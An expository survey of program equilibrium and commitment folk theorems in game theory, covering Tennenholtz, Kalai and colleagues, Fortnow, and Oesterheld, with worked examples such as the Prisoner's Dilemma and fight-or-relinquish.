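# Commitment Folk Theorems and Extensions of Program Equilibrium

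## Games whose players can read one another's strategies

A commitment folk theorem is a result about games in which each player submits a strategy that can respond to the strategies the other players submit. The strategy may be a computer program, a contract or a set of instructions to an agent. Ordinary game theory assumes that players cannot see one another's plans, and under that assumption a game played once can end badly for everyone, even when all the players see a better outcome. When plans are visible and can depend on one another, many more outcomes become stable, and the theorems describe which ones.

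The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its best-known form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He was thinking of software that acts for people on the internet, such as the proxies that bid on eBay. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved a fuller result for two-player games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists smart contracts, transparent institutions and AI agents with readable source code among the things such games could model.

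### Actions, payoffs and guarantees

A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. In a one-shot game the players choose once, simultaneously, and no later round can reward or punish anybody. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), gives these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

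| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing just their own. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, but neither can bring it about alone.

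Players may also randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions, and when two players mix independently, the probability of each cell is the product of their separate probabilities. A correlated strategy assigns probabilities to the cells directly, which allows patterns that independent mixing cannot produce. If a single coin toss decides which player cooperates and which defects, each player's expected payoff is 3. If each player tosses a private coin instead, all four cells are equally likely and each player's expected payoff is 2.75. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish payoffs that are feasible with correlation from those that are feasible without it.

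What can the others force on a player who refuses to go along with them? The answer is the minimax value. For player i it is

v_i = min over the others' mixed strategies of (max over i's own actions of i's expected payoff).

Player i's minimax value is the payoff player i gets by responding as well as possible to the mixture the others choose to lower that payoff most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the opponent cooperates with probability q, a player can earn 1 + 5q by defecting. This is lowest when q = 0, so the minimax value is 1. A payoff combination is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax value.

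Feasibility and individual rationality come from the study of repeated games. When the same players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can cooperate for as long as the other does and defect forever once the other defects. A player who defects then gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round, so a player who cares enough about the future keeps cooperating. The folk theorem, which extends this argument to other games, is the result that every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in some equilibrium.

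A one-shot game has no later round in which to carry out the threat. Any punishment must therefore happen in the same play as the deviation, which requires a player's action to depend on what the other player has chosen to do.

### Programs that read programs

Tennenholtz found the missing dependence in John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer. In that design, a program is both a list of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that the same program or another one can read. Tennenholtz imagines two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, with payoffs that form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each submits a program in an agreed language. A computer runs both programs, each of which outputs a mixed strategy, and these strategies determine the players' payoffs in the usual way.

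The obvious programs simply name an action. Tennenholtz considers another:

*If the other program equals mine, cooperate; else defect.*

When both players submit this program, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 4. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 4. Two copies of the program therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

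Defection beats cooperation in every column of the table, where the opponent's action is fixed, but a program's action can depend on its opponent's text. A program that always defects earns 6 against one that always cooperates but only 1 against the matching program, where a copy of the matching program would have earned 4. The two moves can be simultaneous and still respond to each other because the comparison is between texts, which exist before either program produces an action. Tennenholtz presents this as a rigorous meaning for "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", which is otherwise hard to interpret when both sides say it at once.

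Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a program that always defects is a best reply to another that always defects. Transparency therefore makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not guarantee it.

The matching program is older than the name "program equilibrium". According to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, R. Preston McAfee used it to obtain cooperation in an unpublished 1984 article, as did Howard (1988) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Ariel Rubinstein gave a folk theorem based on such programs in 1998.

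Howard also considers the objection that if both players run the same program, they may not really be two players, and the dilemma may disappear because one individual is facing itself. He replies that two programs could differ in almost everything and compare only the subroutines they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. One can even write programs P and Q such that each recognizes the other but not itself. This reply seems right, because the players have separate payoffs and decide separately which programs to submit, and the equilibrium condition concerns exactly those decisions. Cooperation depends on the programs recognizing each other, and using identical text is just the simplest way to achieve that.

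### The general theorem

The argument generalizes beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz shows that in any finite game, the program equilibrium payoffs are exactly the individually rational payoffs that players can reach with independent mixed strategies. In the terms of Cooper and colleagues, these payoffs are individually rational and feasible without correlation.

The proof starts with a target consisting of one mixed strategy for each player, chosen so that everybody gets at least their minimax value. For each player i, it also uses a combination of the others' mixed strategies that holds i down to v_i. All players submit the same program, which contains all the target and punishment strategies and proceeds as follows.

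1. Go through the other players in order and compare each one's program with this one.
2. At the first program that differs, play the owner's part in the punishment of the player who submitted it, and stop.
3. If every program matches, play the owner's part in the target.

The language includes a term for the index of the player who submitted the program, which is how a single text can produce different actions for different players. If everyone submits the program, all comparisons succeed and the players carry out the target. If player i alone submits something different, every other program finds the mismatch and plays its share of the punishment. Player i then gets at most v_i, which is no more than the target was already paying. No single deviation helps. (Two players who deviate together are another matter, since the program punishes only the first mismatch it finds.)

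Tennenholtz omits the converse, that no equilibrium gives any player less than the minimax value, but it is easy to prove. With two players, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each a mixed strategy that secures the minimax value against anything the opponent does, and each can submit a program that always plays it. With more players, the proof relies on the fact that programs in Tennenholtz's language can test only whether submitted programs match. Every program that differs from all the others therefore gets the same response, and a player can write one that plays a best reply to that response.

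For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows a wide range of equilibrium outcomes. If the target has each player cooperate with probability q, each expects 1 + 4q − q², so every equal payoff from 1 to 4 is possible in some equilibrium. Very unequal payoffs are possible too. If the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates a quarter of the time, the first expects 1 and the second 5.5. The first player cannot gain by submitting a different program, because any deviation is punished and yields at most 1. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the theorem shows which outcomes can be equilibria but not which equilibrium the players will reach.

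All of this assumes that every program chooses an action against every possible opponent. A program containing a loop might run forever against some opponents, and the game would then have no outcome or payoffs. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by allowing only loop-free programs, which always stop. His language has assignments, if-then-else statements, tests of equality, and a command that selects a strategy and ends the run. The proof still works under this restriction because its program needs no loop. However, a program can't decide what to do by running its opponent, since the language has no command for that. For a richer language, Tennenholtz would require every program to reach an action whatever the other players submit, but this condition is hard to check.

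The model also gives a player who submits a badly formed program a payoff lower than any in the original game, so nobody gains by submitting one. An actual machine could realize some of the target strategies only approximately, because a computer that stores k binary digits can represent probabilities only to within 2^−k.

### Where independent randomization falls short

The Prisoner's Dilemma flatters the theorem, because its best symmetric outcome sits in a single cell of the table and the players need no randomness to reach it. Kalai and colleagues use a game they call fight-or-relinquish to show what happens otherwise:

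| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is again better whatever the opponent does, and a player who fights never gets less than 2. An opponent who always fights keeps the player from getting more than 2, so the minimax value is 2 for both. But no cell gives both players more than 2. A player can get more than 2 only if someone relinquishes, and whoever relinquishes gets nothing in that play.

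If the players can correlate their actions, they can share the burden of relinquishing. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the feasible payoffs fill the triangle with corners (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10). Requiring at least 2 for each player leaves a smaller triangle with corners (2,2), (2,8) and (8,2). Its long side, from (2,8) to (8,2), contains the efficient outcomes, in which exactly one player relinquishes every time and the two payoffs add up to 10. In a repeated game, the players could reach the midpoint of that side, (5,5), by taking turns to relinquish, each under threat of permanent fighting if they skipped a turn, but they can't take turns in a game played only once.

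Tennenholtz's programs can randomize, but each does so separately. Suppose each player relinquishes with probability p. A player then earns 2 when both fight, which has probability (1 − p)², and 10 when only the opponent relinquishes, which has probability p(1 − p). The expected payoff is

2(1 − p)² + 10p(1 − p) = 2 + 6p − 8p².

This peaks at p = 3/8, where each player gets 3.125. Kalai and colleagues report the same maximum for a variant of the game with two styles of fighting. The loss comes from failures to coordinate. At p = 3/8, exactly one player relinquishes in only 30 of 64 plays. Both fight in another 25, and in the remaining 9 both relinquish and nobody gets the prize.

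Even with unequal targets, no program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem gives either player a payoff as high as 5, although the triangle extends to 8. If the first player relinquishes with probability p and the second with probability q, their payoffs are (1 − p)(2 + 8q) and (1 − q)(2 + 8p). The most either player can get while the other still receives 2 is 4.5, which the first player gets at p = 1/4 and q = 1/2.

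Players cannot reach (5,5) in Tennenholtz's model because each submits one definite program, and the programs then draw their random numbers independently. A program can read its opponent's entire text but cannot relinquish exactly when the opponent fights. Stronger punishments would not help, since the threat of a fight already deters any departure from (5,5). Tennenholtz acknowledges the limitation in a footnote and leaves mixtures of programs for further study. Kalai and colleagues reach (5,5) by having players randomize over what they submit.

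## Conditional commitment devices and the commitment folk theorem

Players can randomize over conditional strategies only if any two of those strategies produce a definite outcome, and conditional promises often don't. Suppose two shops each advertise an article at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues describe the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player commits to matching the opponent's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them, so the commitments don't determine which happens.

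### Conditioning on the opponent's action

Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote about the matching program) dealt with the problem in a 1971 book by arranging conditional strategies in levels. The lowest level is an ordinary game G. *‘General’ Metagames* (Howard 1974) defines the metagame kG as the game in which player k chooses knowing what the others do in G, so k's strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing they might do. Repeating the step gives another player rules about k's rules, and so on. Each rule refers only to the level below it, which prevents circularity.

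Suppose the base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma and the second player is given four conditional rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, and do the opposite. Cooperation is not yet stable, because a second player who imitates a cooperator could earn 6 instead of 4 by always defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a cooperative equilibrium that appears one level up, where the first player chooses a response to each of the four rules. The second player imitates, while the first cooperates against imitation and defects against the other three rules. If the second player changes rule, the first defects and the second gets at most 1. If the first player defects against imitation, the second also defects and the first gets 1 instead of 4.

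It is hard to say how real players should use this hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how they would decide which level to play and which of them would be the imitator. It also asks why either should expect the other to carry out a visible intention when the other would do better by ignoring it. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called his solution descriptive and not normative. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy found few applications because it is complex.

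Another approach keeps rules about actions on a single level and assigns a payoff to cases where the rules clash. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) give everyone the worst payoff in the game unless the rules fit some combination of actions that every player likes at least as well as any other that fits. With two players, the equilibria reach exactly those cells of the payoff table that give each player at least the pure maximin value, which is the most a player can secure with a single definite action when the opponent sees it and does the most damage. With four or more players, every cell is sustainable, including cells that give a player less than that player could have secured in the original game. This is because the others can write rules that clash with anything a lone deviator tries, which gives everyone the worst payoff. The threat depends on the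 payoff assigned to clashes, since the players may have no way to do as much harm in the original game.

### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues instead let a player's choice depend on the opponent's device rather than on the action that device produces. Each player i has a set of devices D_i. A response function R assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices (d₁, d₂), where the first action is the one d₁ gives player 1 against d₂. The players choose devices simultaneously, and the resulting actions determine the payoffs. Any table with one player's devices as rows, the other's as columns and a pair of actions in every cell defines a device space, so no contradiction can arise.

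The shops' advertisements make sense if each refers to the other's text. Each advertisement can consist of a posted price p and a rule h that turns the competitor's posted price into a selling price, so the two selling prices are h₁(p₂) and h₂(p₁). If both shops post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. Kalai and colleagues would have the newspaper or a legal authority reject advertisements that don't determine a price against every other permitted advertisement.

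If a device space contained only unattractive devices, players would still have to choose one. A voluntary device space avoids this by including a neutral device for each of a player's ordinary actions. The neutral device plays that action whatever device the opponent has chosen, and every opposing device responds the same way to all of that player's neutral devices. A player can therefore play the original game as if nobody had offered any devices.

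Kalai and colleagues illustrate the definition with a divorce settlement that has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can be cooperative (c) or aggressive (a), and can act without a lawyer or hire a flexible or tough one. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, and tough lawyers are always aggressive. The first letter in each cell is the row player's action.

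| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperative | No lawyer, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | c, c | a, a | a, c | a, a |
| **Tough lawyer** | a, a | a, a | a, c | a, a |
| **No lawyer, cooperative** | c, a | c, a | c, c | c, a |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | a, a | a, a | a, c | a, a |

The last two rows contain the neutral devices, which represent spouses without a lawyer. In every column, the opponent's action is the same in both rows because a lawyer can't see what an unrepresented spouse intends to do, so a flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards an unrepresented spouse who plans to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a flexible lawyer earns 4 against another flexible lawyer, while every other choice earns at most 1. Against any other opponent, a flexible lawyer does at least as well as the other choices. Two flexible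 lawyers therefore form an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate.

Voluntariness also ensures that every equilibrium of the device space gives each player at least their minimax value. A player can still follow the mixed strategy that guarantees this value by randomizing over neutral devices, because the opposing device cannot condition on which neutral device was drawn.

### The theorem and its proof

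The commitment folk theorem is that every finite two-player game has a voluntary device space in which the payoffs of every individually rational correlated strategy arise in some equilibrium. The same space works for all of these strategies. Together with the lower bound on each player's equilibrium payoff, this makes the set of equilibrium payoffs exactly the same as in the folk theorem for repeated games.

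In the proof, Kalai and colleagues construct the space. A device is a triple (x, r, s):

- x is a code for a correlated strategy, which lists the probability of each cell of the payoff table, or else the symbol ⊥, which opts out;
- r is a number between 0 and 1;
- s is a fall-back action.

The response function is

R((x₁, r₁, s₁), (x₂, r₂, s₂)) = f(x₁, r₁ + r₂ − ⌊r₁ + r₂⌋) if x₁ = x₂ ≠ ⊥, and (s₁, s₂) otherwise.

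The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number, so the expression in the first case is the fractional part of r₁ + r₂. The function f divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per cell, each as long as the cell's probability under x, and returns the cell whose segment contains the fractional part. If the codes differ or either player opts out, both players take their fall-back actions. The devices (⊥, 0, s) are neutral, so the space is voluntary.

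To reach a given target, both players submit the code for that target. Each player draws r uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently draws s from the mixed strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax value.

In fight-or-relinquish, a player who fights alone gets 10, a player who relinquishes gets 0, and both get 2 if they both fight. To reach the target (5,5), the code puts probability 1/2 on the cell where only the first player fights and 1/2 on the cell where only the second does. Suppose the first cell covers the lower half of the interval. If the players draw 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3. Its fractional part, 0.3, falls in the first cell, so the first player fights and gets 10, while the second relinquishes and gets 0. Before the draw, each player expects 5. Both choose fighting as the fall-back action because it holds the opponent to 2.

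The first player can't do better by choosing r deliberately. If the first player always submits 0.2, the fractional part falls in the lower half when the second player's number is below 0.3 or at least 0.8, which again has probability 0.5. Any other r gives the same odds, because adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one and discarding the whole part leaves a uniformly random number. This is a jointly controlled lottery, a random draw built from both players' secret choices, whose odds neither player can change alone. Kalai and colleagues take the idea from earlier work by Blum and by Aumann and Maschler.

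The first player does not gain by changing the code either. If the first player submits a code that always awards them the prize, the codes no longer match, so the second player's device fights. The first player then gets at most 2 instead of 5, and opting out has the same result.

If the first player wins with probability p, the expected payoffs are 10p and 10(1 − p). Varying p from 0.2 to 0.8 gives every point on the efficient side of the triangle, from (2,8) to (8,2). The players can reach the points inside the triangle by also fighting with some probability.

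The devices must also be binding. Whoever loses the lottery gets 0 and would rather fight for 2, so they would fight if they could reconsider after the draw.

### Punishments that need randomizing

In fight-or-relinquish the punishment is a single definite action. Kalai and colleagues vary the game to show what happens when it is not. A trend setter and a copier can each fight in style A or style B, and the copier gains when the styles match:

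| Trend setter / Copier | Style A | Style B | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The minimax value is again 2 for both, but a player can hold the other to 2 only by choosing between the styles with equal probability. A copier who always punished in style A would lose 1–3 to a trend setter fighting in style B. Devices in the model always pick a definite action, so a device cannot itself randomize between the styles.

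A player can instead toss a fair coin beforehand to decide whether to submit a device that punishes in style A or one that punishes in style B. The toss would be useless if the opponent's device responded to the style written in the submitted device. The construction prevents this because, when the codes differ, each device plays its own style s regardless of the other's, so the opponent faces each style with equal probability.

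Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the device space, though rich in some respects, is therefore limited in others. It contains no device that reacts to the opponent's s, and none that reads the opponent's r before settling its own. A player whose device could read the opponent's r first could win the lottery every time. The theorem thus depends on partial secrecy, with devices comparing their codes but reacting to each other's random draws only through the sum. Kalai and colleagues say that other proofs with more natural device spaces are possible, and suggest as one remedy that a player's device could punish any opposing device that conditions on how the player's device punishes.

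### What the devices add

Players can correlate their actions without commitment. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action, and nobody gains by disobeying. In fight-or-relinquish this achieves only (2,2), because a player told to relinquish always does better by fighting, which doesn't affect the opponent's message. With commitment devices, a player who submits a different device changes what the opponent does.

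Tennenholtz's programs have that power too, but they mix independently, so they yield at most 3.125 each in the symmetric case. These programs can randomize internally, which makes punishment easier. The devices of Kalai and colleagues cannot, but players can randomize over devices, which makes the joint lottery possible. Kalai and colleagues note that randomizing mentally may be less demanding for a player than building a device that randomizes.

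Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's 1991 result on delegation covers only cells that improve on an equilibrium in definite actions. It does not apply to the game with two fighting styles, which has no such equilibrium.

### Finite devices and more players

The construction uses infinitely many devices, but a finite version can approximate it arbitrarily closely. If the target probabilities are all multiples of 1/n, the players can draw r from the n values 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, and the response can be computed in time polynomial in log n. For (5,5), n = 2 is enough, so each player needs only a coin flip.

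A finite space that reaches every target exactly is rarely possible. Kalai and colleagues show that, for two-player games with rational payoffs, one exists only if the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Fight-or-relinquish illustrates why a slanted side is an obstacle. On its efficient side the two payoffs add up to 10, so the devices in use at an equilibrium there form a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and such a game has only one equilibrium payoff. Each combination of devices in use therefore gives at most one point on that side. A finite space has finitely many such combinations, so it can reach only finitely many of the side's infinitely many points.

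With more than two players the same technique works, and the players who punish a deviation can run a lottery among themselves to correlate their actions. This can reduce the deviator's payoff further than independent punishment can. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and a third wins 1 by guessing whether they showed two heads, two tails or one of each. If the first two choose independently, the best they can do to punish the third is to each show heads with probability 2/3, which lets the third player win with probability 4/9. By correlating their choices, they can make the three events equally likely and reduce this to 1/3. In the many-player version, an outcome is therefore individually rational if it gives each player at least the payoff that correlated punishment can hold them to.

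### Who supplies the devices

Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open whether an outsider provides them or the players develop them. Both would be difficult, because contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out, and a player may modify a program after the opponent has inspected it. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), conditional commitments that one party can make alone are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones, and most conditional commitments in society may need the consent of several parties.

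Contracts that take effect only when both parties sign are the closest everyday equivalent, and Kalai and colleagues offer a way to add the lottery to them. In their example, two people want the same indivisible item. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, each gets 0. They sign a contract and each submit a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first player gets the item, and otherwise the second does. Either player can ensure that both have an expected payoff of 2.5 by picking 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the other writes.

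Public messages can even replace the envelopes. Each player announces a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract depends on whether the players used the same number of primes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can tell how many prime factors a number has until the player who chose it reveals them, so the players have the partial secrecy the lottery needs even though everything they submit is public.

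### Choosing among the equilibria

The theorem makes a vast number of outcomes stable, so players can struggle to coordinate on one. If the first player in fight-or-relinquish submits the code for (5,5) and the second submits the code for (6,4), the codes differ, so both fight and each gets 2, which is worse for both than either target. Kalai and colleagues reply that players can talk first. In a real estate office full of possible contracts, a buyer and a seller who couldn't communicate would be unlikely to sign the same one, but even non-binding conversation makes it fairly likely that they will. This seems plausible when the parties roughly agree on what is fair. Talking helps less when players want different points on the efficient side, since each can hold out for the code they prefer.

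Kalai and colleagues also suggest building device spaces that produce only efficient or fair outcomes. Xiong's preliminary draft *Commitment Design* (2018) pursues this idea with a planner who doesn't know which game the players face. The players have up to K rounds to agree on commitments. In each round, they take turns proposing commitments for themselves and then vote on the whole package. If everyone accepts, the package is binding, and a severe penalty deters anyone from breaking it. If no package wins unanimous acceptance, they play the game without commitments.

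An additional round cannot lower anyone's equilibrium payoff, because each player can veto the first package and get what the shorter negotiation would have given. If the shorter negotiation's result is inefficient, some package would make everyone better off, and Xiong shows that the extra round then raises every payoff. With finitely many outcomes, these improvements must eventually stop at an efficient one. The argument assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless all players are. Without this assumption, Xiong shows only that some equilibrium is efficient.

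These results apply to games where players move in turn and see earlier moves. The folk theorem is about simultaneous games, where Xiong makes every equilibrium efficient only by punishing all the players if they fail to agree. This punishment removes the option of playing the original game, which voluntariness protects. Fight-or-relinquish also violates the condition on payoffs, because a player who relinquishes gets 0 whether the opponent gets 10 or 0.

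*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) also divides commitment into stages. The players change the payoffs in small steps and vote after each step on whether to continue. The steps are small enough that, until the target becomes a Nash equilibrium, there is always an equilibrium that punishes anyone who breaks off.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) raise different objections to conditional commitments in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. They argue that players must reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that commitments that refer to commitments may be infinitely complex. These objections apply more to programs that read programs than to the triples in the folk theorem's proof, which are simple and require players to disclose little more than a code. They do apply to any richer devices.

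In their alternative, each player proposes an action, then everyone sees the proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if all accept; otherwise the players choose freely. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though mutual defection remains one too. Zhu and colleagues tested the scheme on software agents that learn by trial and error, adding a training penalty for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than acting independently. The agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a game about contributing to a common fund they accepted more than 99% of joint proposals, even with ten players.

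But this scheme cannot produce (5,5) in a single play of fight-or-relinquish, because the players see the proposed actions before they consent, and whoever would have to relinquish can refuse and get 2 by fighting. Zhu and colleagues met a similar obstacle in a game where one player's gain was always the other's loss. They overcame it by repeating the game and letting agents commit to several rounds at once, so they could take turns. In Kalai and colleagues' construction, the players consent before they know who will win the lottery, so they can share the prize without a second round.

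## Unrestricted programs: the cost of computing and the need to halt

A program in an ordinary programming language can determine its opponent's action by running the opponent's program. Suppose a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma does this and copies the action. If both players submit this program, the first player's program starts a run of the second's, which starts a new run of the first's, and so on. No run ever ends, so neither program outputs an action.

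Tennenholtz's restriction to loop-free programs rules this out. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows every program but makes computing costly.

### Paying for time

In Fortnow's model each player submits a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that has unlimited memory and can carry out any algorithm. Each machine receives the text of both programs. All payoffs in the original game are zero or more. If player i's program takes t steps to pick its action, the player receives

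δᵗ × (player i's ordinary payoff from the two actions),

where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A million steps then cost a millionth of the payoff, while a trillion steps cost about 63% of it.

A player whose program never halts gets zero. If the opponent's program halts, the opponent gets the best payoff its action could have earned, discounted for its own running time. Running forever therefore cannot hurt an opponent unless the opponent's program is waiting for the result. Programs must be deterministic, but players may randomize over which program to submit.

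Fortnow's folk theorem applies to every correlated strategy that gives each player at least a certain minimum payoff. For any ε > 0, there is a δ below 1 for which some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within ε of what they get from that strategy. The equilibrium is exact, but the payoffs are approximate because the programs take a little time to run and cannot generate every probability distribution.

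Fortnow's theorem also requires each player to have some outcome better than their floor, but the proof needs a stronger condition, that a single correlated strategy gives both players more than their floors. When one player's gain is the other's loss, each may have outcomes above their floor even though no mixture of outcomes puts both players above their floors.

The proof adjusts the target slightly so that every probability is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ. It then assigns each string of n binary digits to a cell of the payoff table, so that each cell's share of the strings equals its probability. Each player draws a string at random and writes it into a program that works as follows.

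1. Check whether the other program is the expected partner, ignoring the string it contains.
2. If it is, combine the two strings by XOR, which gives 0 where their digits agree and 1 where they differ. Play the owner's part in the cell assigned to the result.
3. If it is not, run the other program on the texts actually submitted. When it produces an action, play the reply that gives its owner the lowest payoff.

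In fight-or-relinquish, one digit from each player is enough to reach (5,5). If the XOR of the digits is 0, the first player fights and the second relinquishes, and if it is 1, they swap roles. This is another jointly controlled lottery, so neither player gains by choosing a digit deliberately.

Kalai and colleagues needed devices that could not react freely to each other's random numbers, but Fortnow's programs can read each other's strings. A player could submit a program that reads the opponent's string and picks the winning action. The opponent's program would punish that program, though, because it would not match the expected text.

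### A lower floor

The third step determines the floor. The punishing program knows the deviator's action before choosing its own, so a deviator who plays action a gets the worst payoff that a can produce. The most a deviator can get is therefore

max over the deviator's actions of (min over the opponent's actions of the deviator's payoff).

This is the pure maximin value. Fortnow's printed definitions mix up the two players' payoffs and the labels "minimax" and "maximin", but the proof works only with this value. No equilibrium can give a player much less, because a program that immediately plays the safest action guarantees this value apart from a tiny discount.

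In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. A player who can toss a coin in private wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so the minimax value is 1/2. In Fortnow's model, a player can still choose at random between a heads program and a tails program, but the opponent's program runs whichever one the player submitted and picks the winning reply, so the player's guaranteed payoff is 0.

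| Game | Floor when a player can randomize in private | Floor when the punisher sees the action first |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Fight-or-relinquish | 2 | 2 |
| Fight-or-relinquish with two fighting styles | 2 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | 1/2 | 0 |

The floors differ only in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, the theorem of Kalai and colleagues allows only an expected payoff of 1/2 each, because the payoffs always add up to 1. Fortnow's theorem also allows an equilibrium in which the first player wins about nine times in ten. The second player accepts about 0.1 because any other program would get 0. Fortnow's theorem covers more outcomes than earlier theorems partly because its floors are lower in these games.

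### When computing is not worth the cost

Fortnow shows why the theorem needs room above the floor with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The players could get (1,3) by playing (Up, Left) half the time and (Down, Right) the other half. But the first player can get 1, the most that player can get in any outcome, by playing Up immediately. Checking the other program and computing an XOR only reduces this payoff, and the threat of punishment cannot deter a player who gets the maximum by playing Up. The first player's program must therefore act immediately. If it plays Up with any positive probability, the second player does better with Left than with Right, and the payoffs cannot stay near (1,3).

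In other games, reducing payoffs for computing time helps. In the largest-integer game, two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $100, or each player gets $50 if they tie. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because against any strategy a player can name a number large enough to win almost every time. With Fortnow's programs, each player can submit one that names 1 if it recognizes its partner, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher than its output. Each player then gets slightly less than $50. A player who deviates gets nothing, because their program either names a number and loses or runs forever.

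In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) apply discounting to games in which programs cannot read each other. The largest-integer game then has an equilibrium in which both players spend so long producing huge numbers that the discount reduces their payoffs to zero. They also study a game in which Alice sends Bob a number and Bob wins if he can factor it. In standard game theory, Bob always wins. With discounting, and under an assumption about how the players' discount rates compare, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins exactly when she can quickly generate numbers that are hard to factor on average.

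Fortnow also makes an informal argument about chess. Suppose a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1, and that no fast algorithm plays perfectly. Searching every line of play would take so long that the discounted payoff would be less than the 1 a player gets by resigning at once. Perfect play would not be an equilibrium, and players would do better to search a few promising lines and estimate the rest, as people and chess programs do. Fortnow does not prove that such an equilibrium exists and expects that describing one exactly would be extremely difficult.

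### Programs that need not match

Fortnow's program, like Tennenholtz's, starts by comparing texts, which makes cooperation fragile. As Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in *49*, a podcast interview, an extra space is enough to break it. So is writing "if the programs differ, defect; else cooperate" instead of "if the programs are equal, cooperate; else defect". Two players who independently write these versions both defect, although they had the same idea. The outcome can be even worse with Fortnow's programs. If each program checks for a text slightly different from the other player's, both checks fail and each program starts to run the other. Neither ever stops, and both players get zero.

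The definition of equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing programs while the other's stays fixed, so it doesn't capture this weakness. Oesterheld acknowledges in the interview that robustness is an intuitive idea and that his work does not formalize it as a new kind of equilibrium. Players can sometimes avoid the problem by agreeing on a text in advance, but this is harder when they write complicated programs at different times.

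Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that responds to what its opponent does instead of how its text looks:

*With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but each has probability ε of stopping the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of 19 simulations if ε is 0.05, and the cooperation passes back up to the original program. With the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that always defects gets 6 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. If ε is 0.05, it averages 1.25 instead of the 4 it could get by cooperating.

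Defecting only occasionally does not help the opponent either. Defecting with a small probability d gains it about 2d. But the simulation also shows defection with probability d, so the program defects more often, which lowers the opponent's payoff by about 4(1 − ε)d. Cooperation is therefore the best reply whenever ε is below 1/2.

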